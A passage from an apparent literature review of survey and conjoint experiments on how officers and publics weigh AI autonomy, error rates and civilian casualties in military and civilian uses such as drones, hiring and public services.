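Rathbun and colleagues had planned to make this comparison but instead reported results separately for countries described as white and as nonwhite. When the scenario said that the country was mostly white, the effect of democracy hardly changed. They took this as consistent with their theory, since people who already presume that democracies are white learn nothing new. Tomz and Weeks reply that the same information should have changed how people pictured the nondemocracy, which people supposedly presumed to be nonwhite.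 If both countries are white, a racial difference can't explain why people treat them differently.

Tomz and Weeks seem right about this. In the invented data, telling people that both systems have a low error rate removes the difference in errors they expected, even though most already expected a low rate from the human-approved system.

The theory predicted that democracy would have a smaller effect when the scenario described the country as mostly nonwhite. A second, larger survey found a difference in that direction, but it fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Tomz and Weeks point out that even a significant result would have been ambiguous, because race might change how much democracy matters without being the reason it matters. Aklin and colleagues, who don't take a side, also attribute part of the disagreement to this confusion between eliminated and indirect effects.

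Tomz and Weeks say that controlling for race did not change the effect of democracy, but their data cannot show this. The reported test implies a standard error of about 0.18 for the difference of 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.29 to 0.41. This interval is too wide to tell how much of the effect disappeared. The effect was still statistically significant when people knew the country's race.

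Checking each step of the racial explanation separately gives better evidence against it. The indirect effect is roughly the effect of democracy on beliefs about race multiplied by the effect of those beliefs on support for strikes. In the earlier survey by Dafoe and colleagues, about 16% of people who read about a democracy thought the country was likely to be majority white, compared with 6% of those who read about a nondemocracy. If only 10 in 100 people change their minds about race, each would have to move by about 3.1 points on the support scale to produce an average effect of 0.31. That is a very large shift, and the experiment found no significant effect of race on support (p = 0.15). The calculation is rough because it ignores people who became only slightly more inclined to think the country was white.

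It is harder to establish whether people think about race at all in these surveys. Tomz and Weeks analyzed descriptions of the country that respondents gave in their own words, and none mentioned skin color. Tomz and Weeks suggest that asking directly about race may create beliefs that people would not otherwise have formed. The same objection applies to the guessing group in Aklin and colleagues' design. Someone who has never considered how often a drone misidentifies people will still give a number if asked for one in a survey.

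Rathbun and colleagues also found that words for democracy and whiteness appear in similar contexts in English texts. Tomz and Weeks reversed this result by using a different list of racial terms. Kim (2026) criticized the original method in *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models* but reached results that agree with Rathbun and colleagues'. Such associations in texts are only indirect evidence of what a respondent assumes while reading a scenario.

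### Effects that shrink as profiles get longer

Stating the error rate also makes the profile longer, which may itself change the effect of autonomy. In *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, Fu and Li (2024) had 1,200 Americans choose between imaginary candidates described by two, four, six, eight or ten attributes. The effect of a candidate's gender tended to shrink as the number of attributes rose, although it was larger than expected with eight. They found the same tendency across 67 earlier experiments on candidates.

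Their explanation is limited attention. People give each consideration a weight, the weights add up to 1, and anything missing from the profile gets no weight. Suppose that in real life autonomy would have a weight of 0.2, errors 0.3 and everything else 0.5. An experiment that showed only autonomy would exaggerate its effect by a factor of 1/0.2 = 5. Adding the error rate would lower the factor to 1/(0.2 + 0.3) = 2. The effect of autonomy would fall by more than half even if nobody had inferred anything about errors.

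This is nearly the opposite of the belief-based account, in which respondents fill in what the profile leaves out. The two accounts also lead to different conclusions about which estimate to trust. Fu and Li hold that a longer profile brings the estimate closer to the real-life effect. Aklin and colleagues cite the same finding as a sign that added attributes can block some of the ways a feature affects responses, in which case a longer profile would understate the feature's total effect.

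Fu and Li's experiment can't settle the matter, because the attributes they added were informative. The four-attribute profiles, for instance, included the candidate's tax policy, from which respondents could guess the party. Aklin and colleagues found that people took women for Democrats more often than they did men (57% versus 45%), so some of the gender effect in the shortest profiles could have come from beliefs about party. In Bansak and colleagues' experiment on Senate candidates, however, the filler attributes carried little such information and still weakened the effect of party. Both processes probably contribute.

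In a study of autonomy, part of any difference between the versions with and without an error rate could therefore come from the extra row itself. Researchers could keep the length equal by replacing the error rate with an uninformative row, such as the name of the test site. But a row about wrongful identifications might still attract more attention than a row about a test site.

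## What the military experiments found

Experiments on military AI suggest that people dislike full autonomy, especially in systems that kill, but often care more about errors and civilian deaths. It is less clear how much of the dislike would remain if people knew exactly how well a system performed. Few military experiments have varied autonomy, mission and effectiveness together, and the most thorough one surveyed officers instead of the general public.

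### Officers at two war colleges

In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war against a peer adversary, in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer read nine profiles and rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. *Trust but Verify*, his article for the Modern War Institute, reports nearly 100 usable responses, which yielded more than 800 ratings.

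The profiles varied in autonomy, purpose, precision, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, the platform that carried the AI, and which other country had adopted it. These were some of the average effects:

| Change in the profile | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest instead of lowest civilian casualties | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy instead of mixed control | −0.09 |
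| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |

The marginal mean was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems under mixed control, both on the trusting side of the midpoint. On average, either international regulation or maximum precision offset officers' lower trust in fully autonomous systems. The platform and the other adopters made no clear difference to trust.

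Civilian casualties had more than three times the effect of autonomy, but this ratio depends on the levels used in the profiles. The lowest casualty level was 0 to 2 civilians, and one officer mentioned "1k–2k civilian casualties" in a comment. Most people would lose trust in a system that killed a thousand civilians. If the highest level had been 20, autonomy might have looked about as important as casualties.

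Autonomy also seemed to lower trust more in strikes than in other uses. Lushenko reports a coefficient of −0.12 for fully autonomous strikes, but the article doesn't make clear whether this is the extra penalty for autonomy in strikes or the whole penalty, and the full interaction tables are in a supplement. If strikes were one of four equally common purposes, the first reading implies that full autonomy lowered trust by 0.18 in strikes and 0.06 elsewhere. The second implies that it lowered trust by 0.12 in strikes and about 0.08 elsewhere, an extra penalty of only 0.04. Under either reading, with about 70 ratings for each combination of autonomy and purpose, the extra penalty is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction.

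This design separates autonomy from effectiveness unusually well in one respect, because every profile stated the system's precision, the civilian casualties and the contribution to the mission. The −0.09 is therefore a controlled direct effect. The profiles also presented the casualties as results rather than risks. An officer who trusted an autonomous system less after learning how it had performed might object to autonomy in principle, or might expect the system to do worse next time.

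Trust is different from support. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Someone could trust an autonomous missile to hit its target and still want a treaty against it, or doubt the missile and still support buying it because a rival has one. The officers may not have followed his definition. One wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision", which is a view about who should decide, however reliable the AI is.

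Lushenko presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. But the scenario described military forces using a technology in a war already under way. He argues that officers probably apply similar considerations at every level, but the results are more direct evidence about trust in AI on the battlefield.

The officers also differ from the public in ways that could affect the results. Most were between 36 and 55, had long experience of military operations, and were trained in the laws of war. They were a convenience sample and did not represent even the US military. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. The cadets were more trusting than the officers and more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. If trust differs this much within one profession,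 the officers' −0.09 is a poor guide to how civilians would respond.

### Stated risk and the identity of the enemy

The 2022 drone experiment had only American respondents and described a strike on Boko Haram. People may tolerate autonomous weapons more readily when the targets are terrorists, so the large effect of risk information might not extend to other wars or other countries.

In a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, Rosendorf and colleagues varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Risk information had similar effects in all four countries, and the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

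The lack of a significant difference between a terrorist group and an aggressive state is reassuring about the earlier experiment, but it does not establish that the enemy is irrelevant. Respondents may have had little sympathy for either one. The enemy is also only part of what "target" can mean, and respondents might still distinguish between soldiers and equipment, or between an isolated camp and a crowded city.

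Rosendorf and colleagues randomized the risk and the enemy, so they can separate the effects of those two features on support for autonomous weapons. They did not randomize autonomy, so their comparisons do not measure its effect with the mission and the risk held fixed.

### Reliability and blame

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found little sign that people think a weapon system is less reliable when it is described as more autonomous. This is evidence against the idea that people oppose autonomous weapons mainly because they expect mistakes. In three experiments on a representative sample of the US public, they varied how much control a human or a machine had and measured support for using military force, trust in the system, and blame for the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians.

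Trust in the system's reliability hardly changed between full human control and full machine autonomy. Interpersonal trust, the kind people usually place in another person, fell as the machine became more autonomous.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier drone research, in which 300 Americans on average expected the autonomous drone to misidentify targets more often than the piloted one. One explanation is that reliability covers more than misidentification. People might expect an autonomous drone to fly well, keep working under fire and complete its mission, but also expect it to confuse a farmer with an insurgent. These beliefs could cancel out when people answer a general question about reliability.

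Asking people to rate both drones may also affect their answers. The 300 Americans guessed the risk for both, which encourages people to think about how the two differ. Someone who rates a single drone has to choose their own standard, and may judge a piloted drone against other aircraft and an autonomous one against other robots. A researcher could check this by asking one group about both drones and another about only one, with the same question about misidentification.

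Zwald and colleagues also found that people blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous, which makes sense because an operator who did not choose the target had less to do with the mistake. This does not mean that people found the deaths more acceptable, since they may have blamed the commander, the manufacturer or the government instead, or been troubled that nobody was suitable to blame.

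People also assign blame after something has gone wrong, whereas a preference about autonomy concerns what the armed forces should do beforehand. A person could blame the operator less and still prefer human control, perhaps because they want someone to be answerable. To learn whether blaming the operator less lowers support, researchers would have to change people's beliefs about accountability, which the statement in the 2022 experiment failed to do.

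### Moral convictions that depend on results

It is tempting to divide opponents of autonomous weapons into people with moral objections and people who care about results. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that these are two separate questions. One is whether a person holds their view as a moral conviction. The other is whether the view concerns the inherent nature of the technology or its outcomes. The combinations give four kinds of reasoning, which they named in their 2020 draft, *Morally Opposed?*:

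| | Concerned with outcomes | Concerned with the technology itself |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | Moral outcome | Moral instinct |
| No moral conviction | Operational outcome | Technology skeptic |

Opponents of an autonomous drone may react differently to learning that it kills fewer civilians than a piloted one, depending on why they oppose it. Those who reason from moral outcomes may now support it and may even think it wrong to use the piloted drone. Those who reason from operational outcomes may change their minds only if it also completes more missions. Those who object to the technology itself, whether as a matter of conscience or from a general suspicion of new machines, have less reason to change their minds.

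Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. Moral conviction was common, but opponents of autonomous weapons had mixed reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This fits Horowitz's 2016 experiment, in which context changed people's support.

Experiments that vary only the error rate can't distinguish all four groups. Someone whose moral conviction is about civilian deaths will respond strongly to errors, but so may someone with no moral conviction who wants effective weapons. A strong response to errors therefore doesn't show that morality is unimportant. Opposition that remains at a low error rate doesn't show a moral objection either, because a technology skeptic would also remain opposed. To tell the groups apart, researchers need to vary the outcomes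 and also ask about moral conviction, preferably with enough time between the two that the question doesn't influence the answers.

Horowitz and Maxey also expect an attitude's stability to depend on the kind of reasoning behind it. In the drone example, people who care about outcomes could come to support the weapon if it had a good safety record, and could turn against it again after a widely reported accident. A survey taken before anyone has seen the weapon in use can't show which will happen.

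### What opponents choose when control has a price

In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) gave people a more practical way to express their priorities. Between March and May 2023, they asked 1,980 Australians to improve the designs of an autonomous submarine that clears mines and an autonomous drone that drops bombs. Each improvement had a cost, and the budget covered at most about a quarter of the options.

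For the submarine, respondents could spend money on more human involvement in decisions, better sonar, more batteries or greater use of Australian suppliers. The drone had seven possible additions, including human-assisted decisions, video recordings of bombings, a geographical restriction and an emergency communication system. The researchers stated that the basic submarine would detonate a mine only if it was 99% sure it had found one, and that the basic drone had struck its intended target in 98% of cases.

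When asked directly, a third of the respondents opposed autonomous systems that can select and attack targets. In the design tasks, these opponents chose different combinations of features and different amounts of human control. In their explanations, respondents also raised other concerns, such as whether the system was reliable, whether anyone could verify what it had done, and whether it could be retrieved.

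People can therefore oppose autonomous weapons without ranking human control above every other feature. But the task could not show how many opponents would accept either system, because it did not let them choose to build neither.

The choices also depended on the prices. If human involvement had cost half as much, more people might have bought it even if they cared about it no more. Some people may also have bought it to reduce errors. The basic accuracy rates applied before any improvements, so respondents could expect a human to catch some of the remaining 2% of bad strikes.

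The difference between the submarine and the drone can't be attributed to lethality, because the two tasks also offered different features, and respondents moved sliders in one and selected whole features in the other. A randomized version could offer the same improvements for both systems and vary the price of human control. The price at which people stopped buying it would show how much they valued it relative to the alternatives.

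### When the type of weapon matters by itself

An experiment on other kinds of weapons suggests that people could plausibly object to autonomy even if a study did hold civilian deaths and effectiveness fixed, without necessarily disbelieving the figures.

*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in January 2023 with 1,046 American adults. The experiment varied a military strike's expected civilian casualties, its effectiveness and the type of weapon. Casualties had the strongest influence, and effectiveness mattered too. According to a summary from Peace Research Center Prague, *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, people favored strikes with fewer casualties even when this reduced the chance of success.

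The type of weapon still mattered when the other two attributes were the same. Respondents liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They often favored the strike that used the weapon they liked more, even when the other strike was more effective or killed fewer civilians.

Allison and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people use weapon types as mental shortcuts. People associate the word "nuclear" with indiscriminate destruction, even when the profile gives a low number of deaths. The label may also lead people to assume consequences that the profile leaves out, such as radiation, retaliation or a violation of international law.

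"Autonomous weapon" might work as a label in the same way, with films about killer robots influencing people as pictures of Hiroshima do for nuclear weapons. But Allison and colleagues did not vary autonomy, so their results can't show whether it does, or where an autonomous weapon would fall in the order. Autonomy may also be a weaker category, because most people have known for decades that nuclear weapons are different, but many have probably never thought about whether a missile strike needs an officer's approval.

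Their design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could describe only conventional strikes, keep the casualty and effectiveness attributes, and replace weapon type with the autonomy level. Half of the autonomous profiles could use the label "autonomous weapon", and the other half could use plain sentences about approval and vetoes. Because the system would be the same in both halves, any drop in support with the label would measure the associations of the words.

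### Six fixed questions in nine countries

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, covered far more people than any of these experiments. Between January and March 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses differed in lethality and automation, and these were the average ratings in the United States:

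| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding supply routes in satellite images: 5.22 | Recommending evacuation routes: 5.15 | Controlling drones that disrupt communications: 4.99 |
| Lethal | Identifying targets for air strikes: 4.85 | Suggesting attack options in combat: 4.83 | Destroying enemy units without human intervention: 4.31 |

The rating falls from left to right by 0.23 in the non-lethal row and by 0.54 in the lethal row. The drop was also larger for lethal uses in Germany (0.77 against 0.42), the United Kingdom (0.78 against 0.37) and Taiwan (0.32 against 0.04). The autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country, but its average was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

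Autonomy appears to matter more when the system kills, but the six questions can't isolate that interaction as a factorial experiment would, because they differ in much more than lethality and automation. Recommending an evacuation route saves lives, while disrupting communications is an attack. The autonomous lethal system is a defense system, which may make it more acceptable than a weapon that seeks out people. The effect of autonomy is therefore aliased, to use the term from the immigration example, with the effects of the mission and the target.

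Even the automation levels are hard to tell apart. An AI that identifies targets and an AI that suggests attack options both leave the decision to someone else, so it is unclear why only the latter counts as having a human in the loop. In the question about drones, an AI system controls them, but whether an officer can intervene is left unspecified. Only the question about destroying enemy units explicitly rules out human intervention, which could explain part of the larger drop in the lethal row.

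The questions also don't state an error rate, so a low rating is as ambiguous as a "no" in the Gallup poll. Surveying 90,000 people would make the averages more precise, but those averages would still compare different missions.

A fixed set of questions can measure some things that a conjoint experiment measures poorly. It shows how acceptable people find specific, realistic uses, and it lets researchers compare countries on the same wording. Because everyone rates all six uses, researchers can also see which people distinguish between them. Respondents could also say that they were unable to judge. In the United States, 221 of the 1,000 respondents gave no rating for the autonomous lethal system, and a forced choice would have recorded their uncertainty as a preference.

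Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes were associated with support for military AI. People who rated the benefits of AI for society one point higher on a seven-point scale rated military AI 0.45 points higher on average. People who were more willing to use military force also tended to be more supportive. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to the average of the six ratings (a standardized coefficient of −0.02) but more clearly associated with lower ratings of the autonomous lethal system (−0.17). People seem to apply this principle to autonomous lethal systems and not to military AI in general.

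American respondents gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Yet they rated the autonomous defense system at 4.31, slightly on the appropriate side of the scale. Some may have pictured it destroying missiles or empty vehicles. Others may have agreed with the principle in the abstract but made an exception for defending their own troops. A poll that asked only about the principle would have made opposition to such systems look much firmer than it is.

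People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may want their own country to have AI because they regard it as dangerous. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) also examines whether external threats drive support for autonomous weapons, using observational and experimental evidence from 2,500 Americans.

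A more mundane explanation is that some people choose high numbers on almost any scale. That would make support correlate positively with perceived risks, perceived benefits and confidence in the international order, as it does in the data. Because Jungherr and colleagues did not randomize any of these attitudes, they can't tell which explanation is right, and they make no causal claims.

### Comparing the findings

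The studies differ in what they varied and what respondents judged, and these differences limit what each can say about autonomy:

| Study | Respondents | What differed between the descriptions or choices | What respondents did | What it can say about autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lushenko | Nearly 100 US officers | Autonomy and eight other attributes, at random | Rated their trust | Its effect on officers' trust with performance stated |
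| Rosendorf and colleagues | Publics in four countries | Stated risk and the enemy, at random | Expressed support | How risk changes support for autonomous weapons |
| Zwald and colleagues | US public, three experiments | Human or machine control, at random | Expressed support, trust and blame | Its effects on trust and on blame for the operator |
| Horowitz and Maxey | Two US surveys | Kinds of reasoning about the technology | Expressed attitudes and convictions | Why people object |
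| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 1,980 Australians | Design features with set prices | Designed two systems | Which features people choose over human control |
| Allison and colleagues | 1,046 US adults | Casualties, effectiveness and weapon type, at random | Judged military strikes | Nothing directly, since autonomy did not vary |
| Jungherr and colleagues | 9,000 people in nine countries | Six fixed uses of AI | Rated appropriateness | Which uses people accept, with the mission mixed in |

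The evidence is most consistent on harm to civilians. Casualties had the largest effect on the officers' trust and the American public's support for strikes, and the risk of hitting the wrong target mattered in all four countries where Rosendorf and colleagues asked about it. Officers and civilians also disliked full autonomy, but no study in the table measures how full autonomy affects public support while randomly varying both the mission and the error rate.

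Comparing effect sizes across studies is risky. In the American part of the nine-country survey, ratings dropped by 0.54 between the lethal uses, or 9% of the range of the 1-to-7 scale. Full autonomy lowered the officers' trust by the same share of a 0-to-1 scale. The match is a coincidence, because the first figure compares a system that identifies targets with a defense system that destroys them, while the second averages over strikes, intelligence collection and other missions with the casualties already known.

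## What the experiments on civilian uses found

None of the military experiments on the general public randomly varied autonomy, mission and error rate together, but a mostly civilian one did. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, Kreps and colleagues showed 1,008 American adults descriptions of AI systems for driverless cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance or social media moderation. Each description had a random autonomy level, accuracy rate and regulator, and people rated their support from 1 to 5. These were the main effects:

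| Change in the description | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy instead of manual control | −0.128 |
| Mixed instead of manual control | +0.021 (not significant) |
| 90% accuracy instead of 85% | +0.122 |
| 99% accuracy instead of 85% | +0.386 |

### The price of full autonomy

On average, a fully autonomous system that was right 90% of the time got about as much support as a manual one that was right 85% of the time. Over the whole range of 14 points, each extra point of accuracy added about 0.0276 to support, so the gain that would offset full autonomy is:

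0.128 / 0.0276 ≈ 4.6 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 8 points, assuming that the two estimates are independent.

The unclear label "manual" makes this figure less reliable. If people ignored the accuracy rate of manual systems, the average understates how much accuracy matters for systems that act alone. The 99% level was also labeled "maximum precision", which may have impressed people more than the number did.

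The 4.6 points also average over errors as different as a wrongly removed post and a fatal mistake in surgery.

All these effects are modest. Full autonomy changed support by about 3% of the scale's range, and the four attributes together accounted for 2.4% of the variation in ratings. Much of the remaining variation presumably came from people's general attitudes toward AI and from careless answers.

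### What an average over five domains hides

The −0.128 could mean that full autonomy lowered support by 0.128 in every domain, or that it lowered support for armed drones by 0.64 and had no effect in the other domains.

Armed drones got about as much support as driverless cars, but that comparison averages over the autonomy levels, so it doesn't show whether the effect of autonomy differs between the two. People could support drones and cars equally on average and still object to autonomy only in drones. Researchers would need to estimate the interaction between autonomy and domain, but the interactions that Kreps and colleagues list are between domain and respondents' ethnicity.

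Their data could reveal only a large difference between domains in the effect of autonomy. Each domain has about a fifth of the 5,040 ratings, so the standard error of the effect within one domain is about 0.043 × √5 ≈ 0.10. The difference between the effects in two domains would have a margin of error of about 0.27, twice the size of the average effect.

Their second experiment provides tentative evidence that the domains differ, in a perhaps unexpected direction. Support for AI in content moderation was significantly lower when its purpose was to substitute for human judgment than when it was to enhance it, whereas support for AI in drones was higher when it would substitute. Kreps and colleagues suggest that people may not know how drones work, or may be more open to autonomous drones than scholars believe.

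In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg had 14,239 people in seven countries judge proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare in December 2025, and estimated the effects separately for each domain. Respondents' preference for safety over innovation was about equally strong in all three domains, but their preference for international over national regulation was stronger for warfare. Researchers who plan to compare domains can also estimate effects separately, since a pooled estimate would have hidden this difference. Autonomy was not one of the attributes, so no one has yet made the same comparison for autonomy.

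### Human involvement as an attribute

In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked about 2,000 people in the UK in December 2019 to choose between pairs of systems for processing work visas, and then between systems for parking permits. The systems varied at random in how much of the decision an algorithm made instead of an official (25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), the algorithm's accuracy, the cost and the possibility of appeal.

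For visas, increasing the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% raised a system's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, while giving the official 75% of the decision instead of none raised it by 4 points. Human involvement mattered even less for parking permits. When officials had a lot of discretion over who got a permit, people seemed to prefer giving them only 25% of the decision, but the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.1).

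The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues gave a very different picture. Having a human make the final decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The same calculation as before gives these trade-offs:

| Experiment | Loss of human control | Gain that offsets it |
|---|---|---|
| Five uses of AI, United States | Full autonomy instead of manual control | About 5 points of accuracy |
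| Work visas, UK | Official makes none of the decision instead of 75% | About 4 points of accuracy |
| Hiring, United States | AI decides alone instead of a human deciding | About 19 points fewer wrongful rejections |

Wang and colleagues caution that comparing effects in this way does not give true rates of exchange, but the gap between 4 or 5 points and 19 is still large. Part of it may arise because wrongful rejections are a share of qualified applicants, while accuracy usually refers to all decisions. If only 30% of applicants are qualified, reducing wrongful rejections by 19 points raises overall accuracy by 0.3 × 19 ≈ 6 points, close to the other two figures.

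The wording probably matters too. In the hiring experiment, "human decides" made clear who made the final decision. British respondents who read that an algorithm made 75% of a decision couldn't tell whether the official could overrule it. Every system described to them involved both a human and an algorithm, and even at 100% they read that an administrator processed the application.

Other results suggest that people care more about who makes the final decision than about how much work the human does. In Kreps and colleagues' experiment, mixed control got about as much support as manual control. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 participants evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a human judge's, but the gap disappeared when a judge reviewed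 the algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. Chen and colleagues warn that institutions could use token oversight to make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

### Whether people want humans to catch mistakes

If people want human involvement because humans catch an algorithm's mistakes, they should value it more when the algorithm is less accurate. Horvath and colleagues found little sign of this. For visas, the benefit of 99% accuracy over 80% was only about 2 points smaller when the official made 75% of the decision than when the official made none. But the margin of error was about 4 points, as large as the effect of human involvement itself.

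Wang and colleagues tested the idea more precisely with the right to have a human re-review a rejection. This right raised a system's chance of being chosen by 16 points on average, and the effect varied by less than 3 points between the lowest and highest error rates. They conclude that applicants may value such rights partly for their own sake. But the profiles didn't say how well the reviews worked, and someone who expected reviewers to uphold rejections without checking them would have little reason to value the right more when errors were common.

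The researchers didn't find that participants valued human involvement more as errors rose, but they couldn't show that its value stayed constant. This test is also less informative because the stated error rate already included the human's corrections, so even someone who cared only about errors might value human involvement equally at every error rate.

### When the comparison changes more than autonomy

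Some experiments with randomly assigned scenarios don't isolate autonomy. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in the UK read three scenarios, one each about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In each, either humans or an AI system did the work, and some of the AI scenarios added a paragraph about a risk.

Trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale when the AI did the work and the scenario mentioned no risks. But the AI scenarios also described work that was done better. In the human version of the welfare scenario, a standard application often took four to six weeks and officials sometimes overlooked documents. In the AI version, straightforward cases often took less than 24 hours, and the system applied the rules consistently and saved money. The scenarios were assigned at random, but because autonomy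 and effectiveness changed together, people might have trusted the government just as much if its human officials had become that fast.

The same AI scenarios also increased people's sense that they were losing control over government, by 0.36 points on a similar scale. Asking only about trust would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about whether people liked the change from asking only about control. The scenarios described better service, so the greater sense of lost control is unlikely to come from expecting worse results.

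The added risks had much larger effects. One paragraph described an AI tax system that had replaced so many experts that the authority could hardly check its decisions. With that kind of dependence on AI, 82% of respondents felt a loss of control, compared with 45% when humans did the work. Because these paragraphs also described systematic errors and failed oversight, the results show how people react to AI that has gone wrong in particular ways rather than to a given level of autonomy.

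Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) randomized less in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do, from none (0) to all of it (4). Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The survey software chose each task at random from five in the same area, but it did not vary the agent's performance or its autonomy, which people chose in their answers.

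People wanted to delegate more in travel (average 2.40) than in mental health and emotional support (1.51). They also trusted AI much more with travel, so the difference reflects both their views on delegation and how well they expect AI to perform. Across all areas, each extra point of trust was associated with an increase of about 0.47 points on the delegation scale. But trust was not randomized, and people who already want to hand over a task may report more trust for that reason.

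Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", where an agent does much of the work but a human keeps control of important decisions. Their evidence is mixed. One respondent wanted an agent to work autonomously but also to "approve and review major changes" themselves. Only 9% of the written answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final say, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Some people may have assumed they would have the final say and so not mentioned it. People who wanted the AI to do none of a task were not asked for a written answer.

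### Whose autonomy?

Lünich, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. Shaping the Use of AI in the Workplace*, report a conjoint study of about 2,800 employees in Germany, conducted in May 2026. The employees' own autonomy had the strongest influence on which AI systems they preferred. They favored systems that they could use at their own discretion and clearly rejected mandatory use. Because this autonomy belonged to the employees rather than the AI, the result only seems to contradict Kreps and colleagues.

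An employee's freedom to use a system and the system's freedom to act are separate attributes. A company could let its employees choose whether to use a program that then makes decisions alone, or force them to use one that only makes suggestions. The hiring experiment varied something close to both attributes. Letting the AI decide alone made a system less popular, while letting applicants ask for a human evaluation from the start raised its chance of being chosen by 13 points. Someone who pooled studies by looking for effects of "autonomy" would average effects with opposite meanings.

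The word "autonomy" has other uses in this literature. Horvath and colleagues describe officials' discretion as a degree of autonomy, and the imaginary assistant in Pauketat and colleagues' experiments was autonomous because it could turn itself on and pursue its own interests. Researchers can avoid confusion by naming what they varied, such as "the AI decides without approval" or "employees may refuse to use it".

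The German employees also cared about workload and training, while the quality of the AI's output was less decisive than in most of the other studies. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) describes a survey in which accuracy outweighed every other attribute, although having a clinician present also made people more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit. The difference may be because employees can often correct a poor draft, while patients may not notice a wrong diagnosis.

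### Agreement with the military results

In both civilian and military studies, people tend to prefer some human control to none, and large changes in errors or harm usually matter more to them than autonomy. In the hiring experiment, however, human involvement mattered about as much as the largest change in errors.

The size of the autonomy effect differs more. On a 0-to-1 scale, moving from mixed control to full autonomy lowered trust by about 0.035 among Kreps and colleagues' respondents, compared with 0.09 among Lushenko's officers. Both studies measured trust and used the same autonomy scale, so differences in outcome or autonomy labels can't explain the gap. It could come from the officers' training, the wartime setting or the other attributes in the profiles. In the civilian experiment, full autonomy had similar effects on trust and support, lowering them by 0.114 and 0.128 respectively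 on the original scale.

In one comparison, Americans appeared more willing to give up human control over an air strike than over a job application, even though an air strike puts lives at stake. In the 2022 drone experiment, most people chose the autonomous drone once it was slightly less likely to hit civilians. In the hiring experiment, the rate of wrongful rejections had to fall by about 19 points to make up for the loss of a human decision.

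The designs could easily have produced this result. The job seekers saw six features of each system, while the drone respondents saw one stated difference in risk, which probably got most of their attention. Many people would also give up a lot to save civilians. Finally, the job seekers were judging systems that might one day reject them, while the drone respondents were judging a strike on a village in Nigeria. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people subject to a decision react differently from observers.

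Respondents' starting beliefs may also differ between studies, since the studies run from 2019 to 2026. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 workers. Working for an "AI boss" had little effect on people's views about using AI in government decisions, but factual information changed those views significantly. Survey answers could therefore depend on what respondents had already read about AI.

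A trial registered in May 2026 would remove some of these differences. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) planned to randomly assign about 1,500 Americans to read about either weapons or AI judges, acting either alone or under human oversight. Respondents would first say whether they preferred the AI system to human decision-making when the scenario stated no difference in results, and then how much better the AI system's results would have to be for them to accept it. People who rejected even the largest improvements would count as "never-switchers". Chan and Kurtis had not published results by early December 2026.

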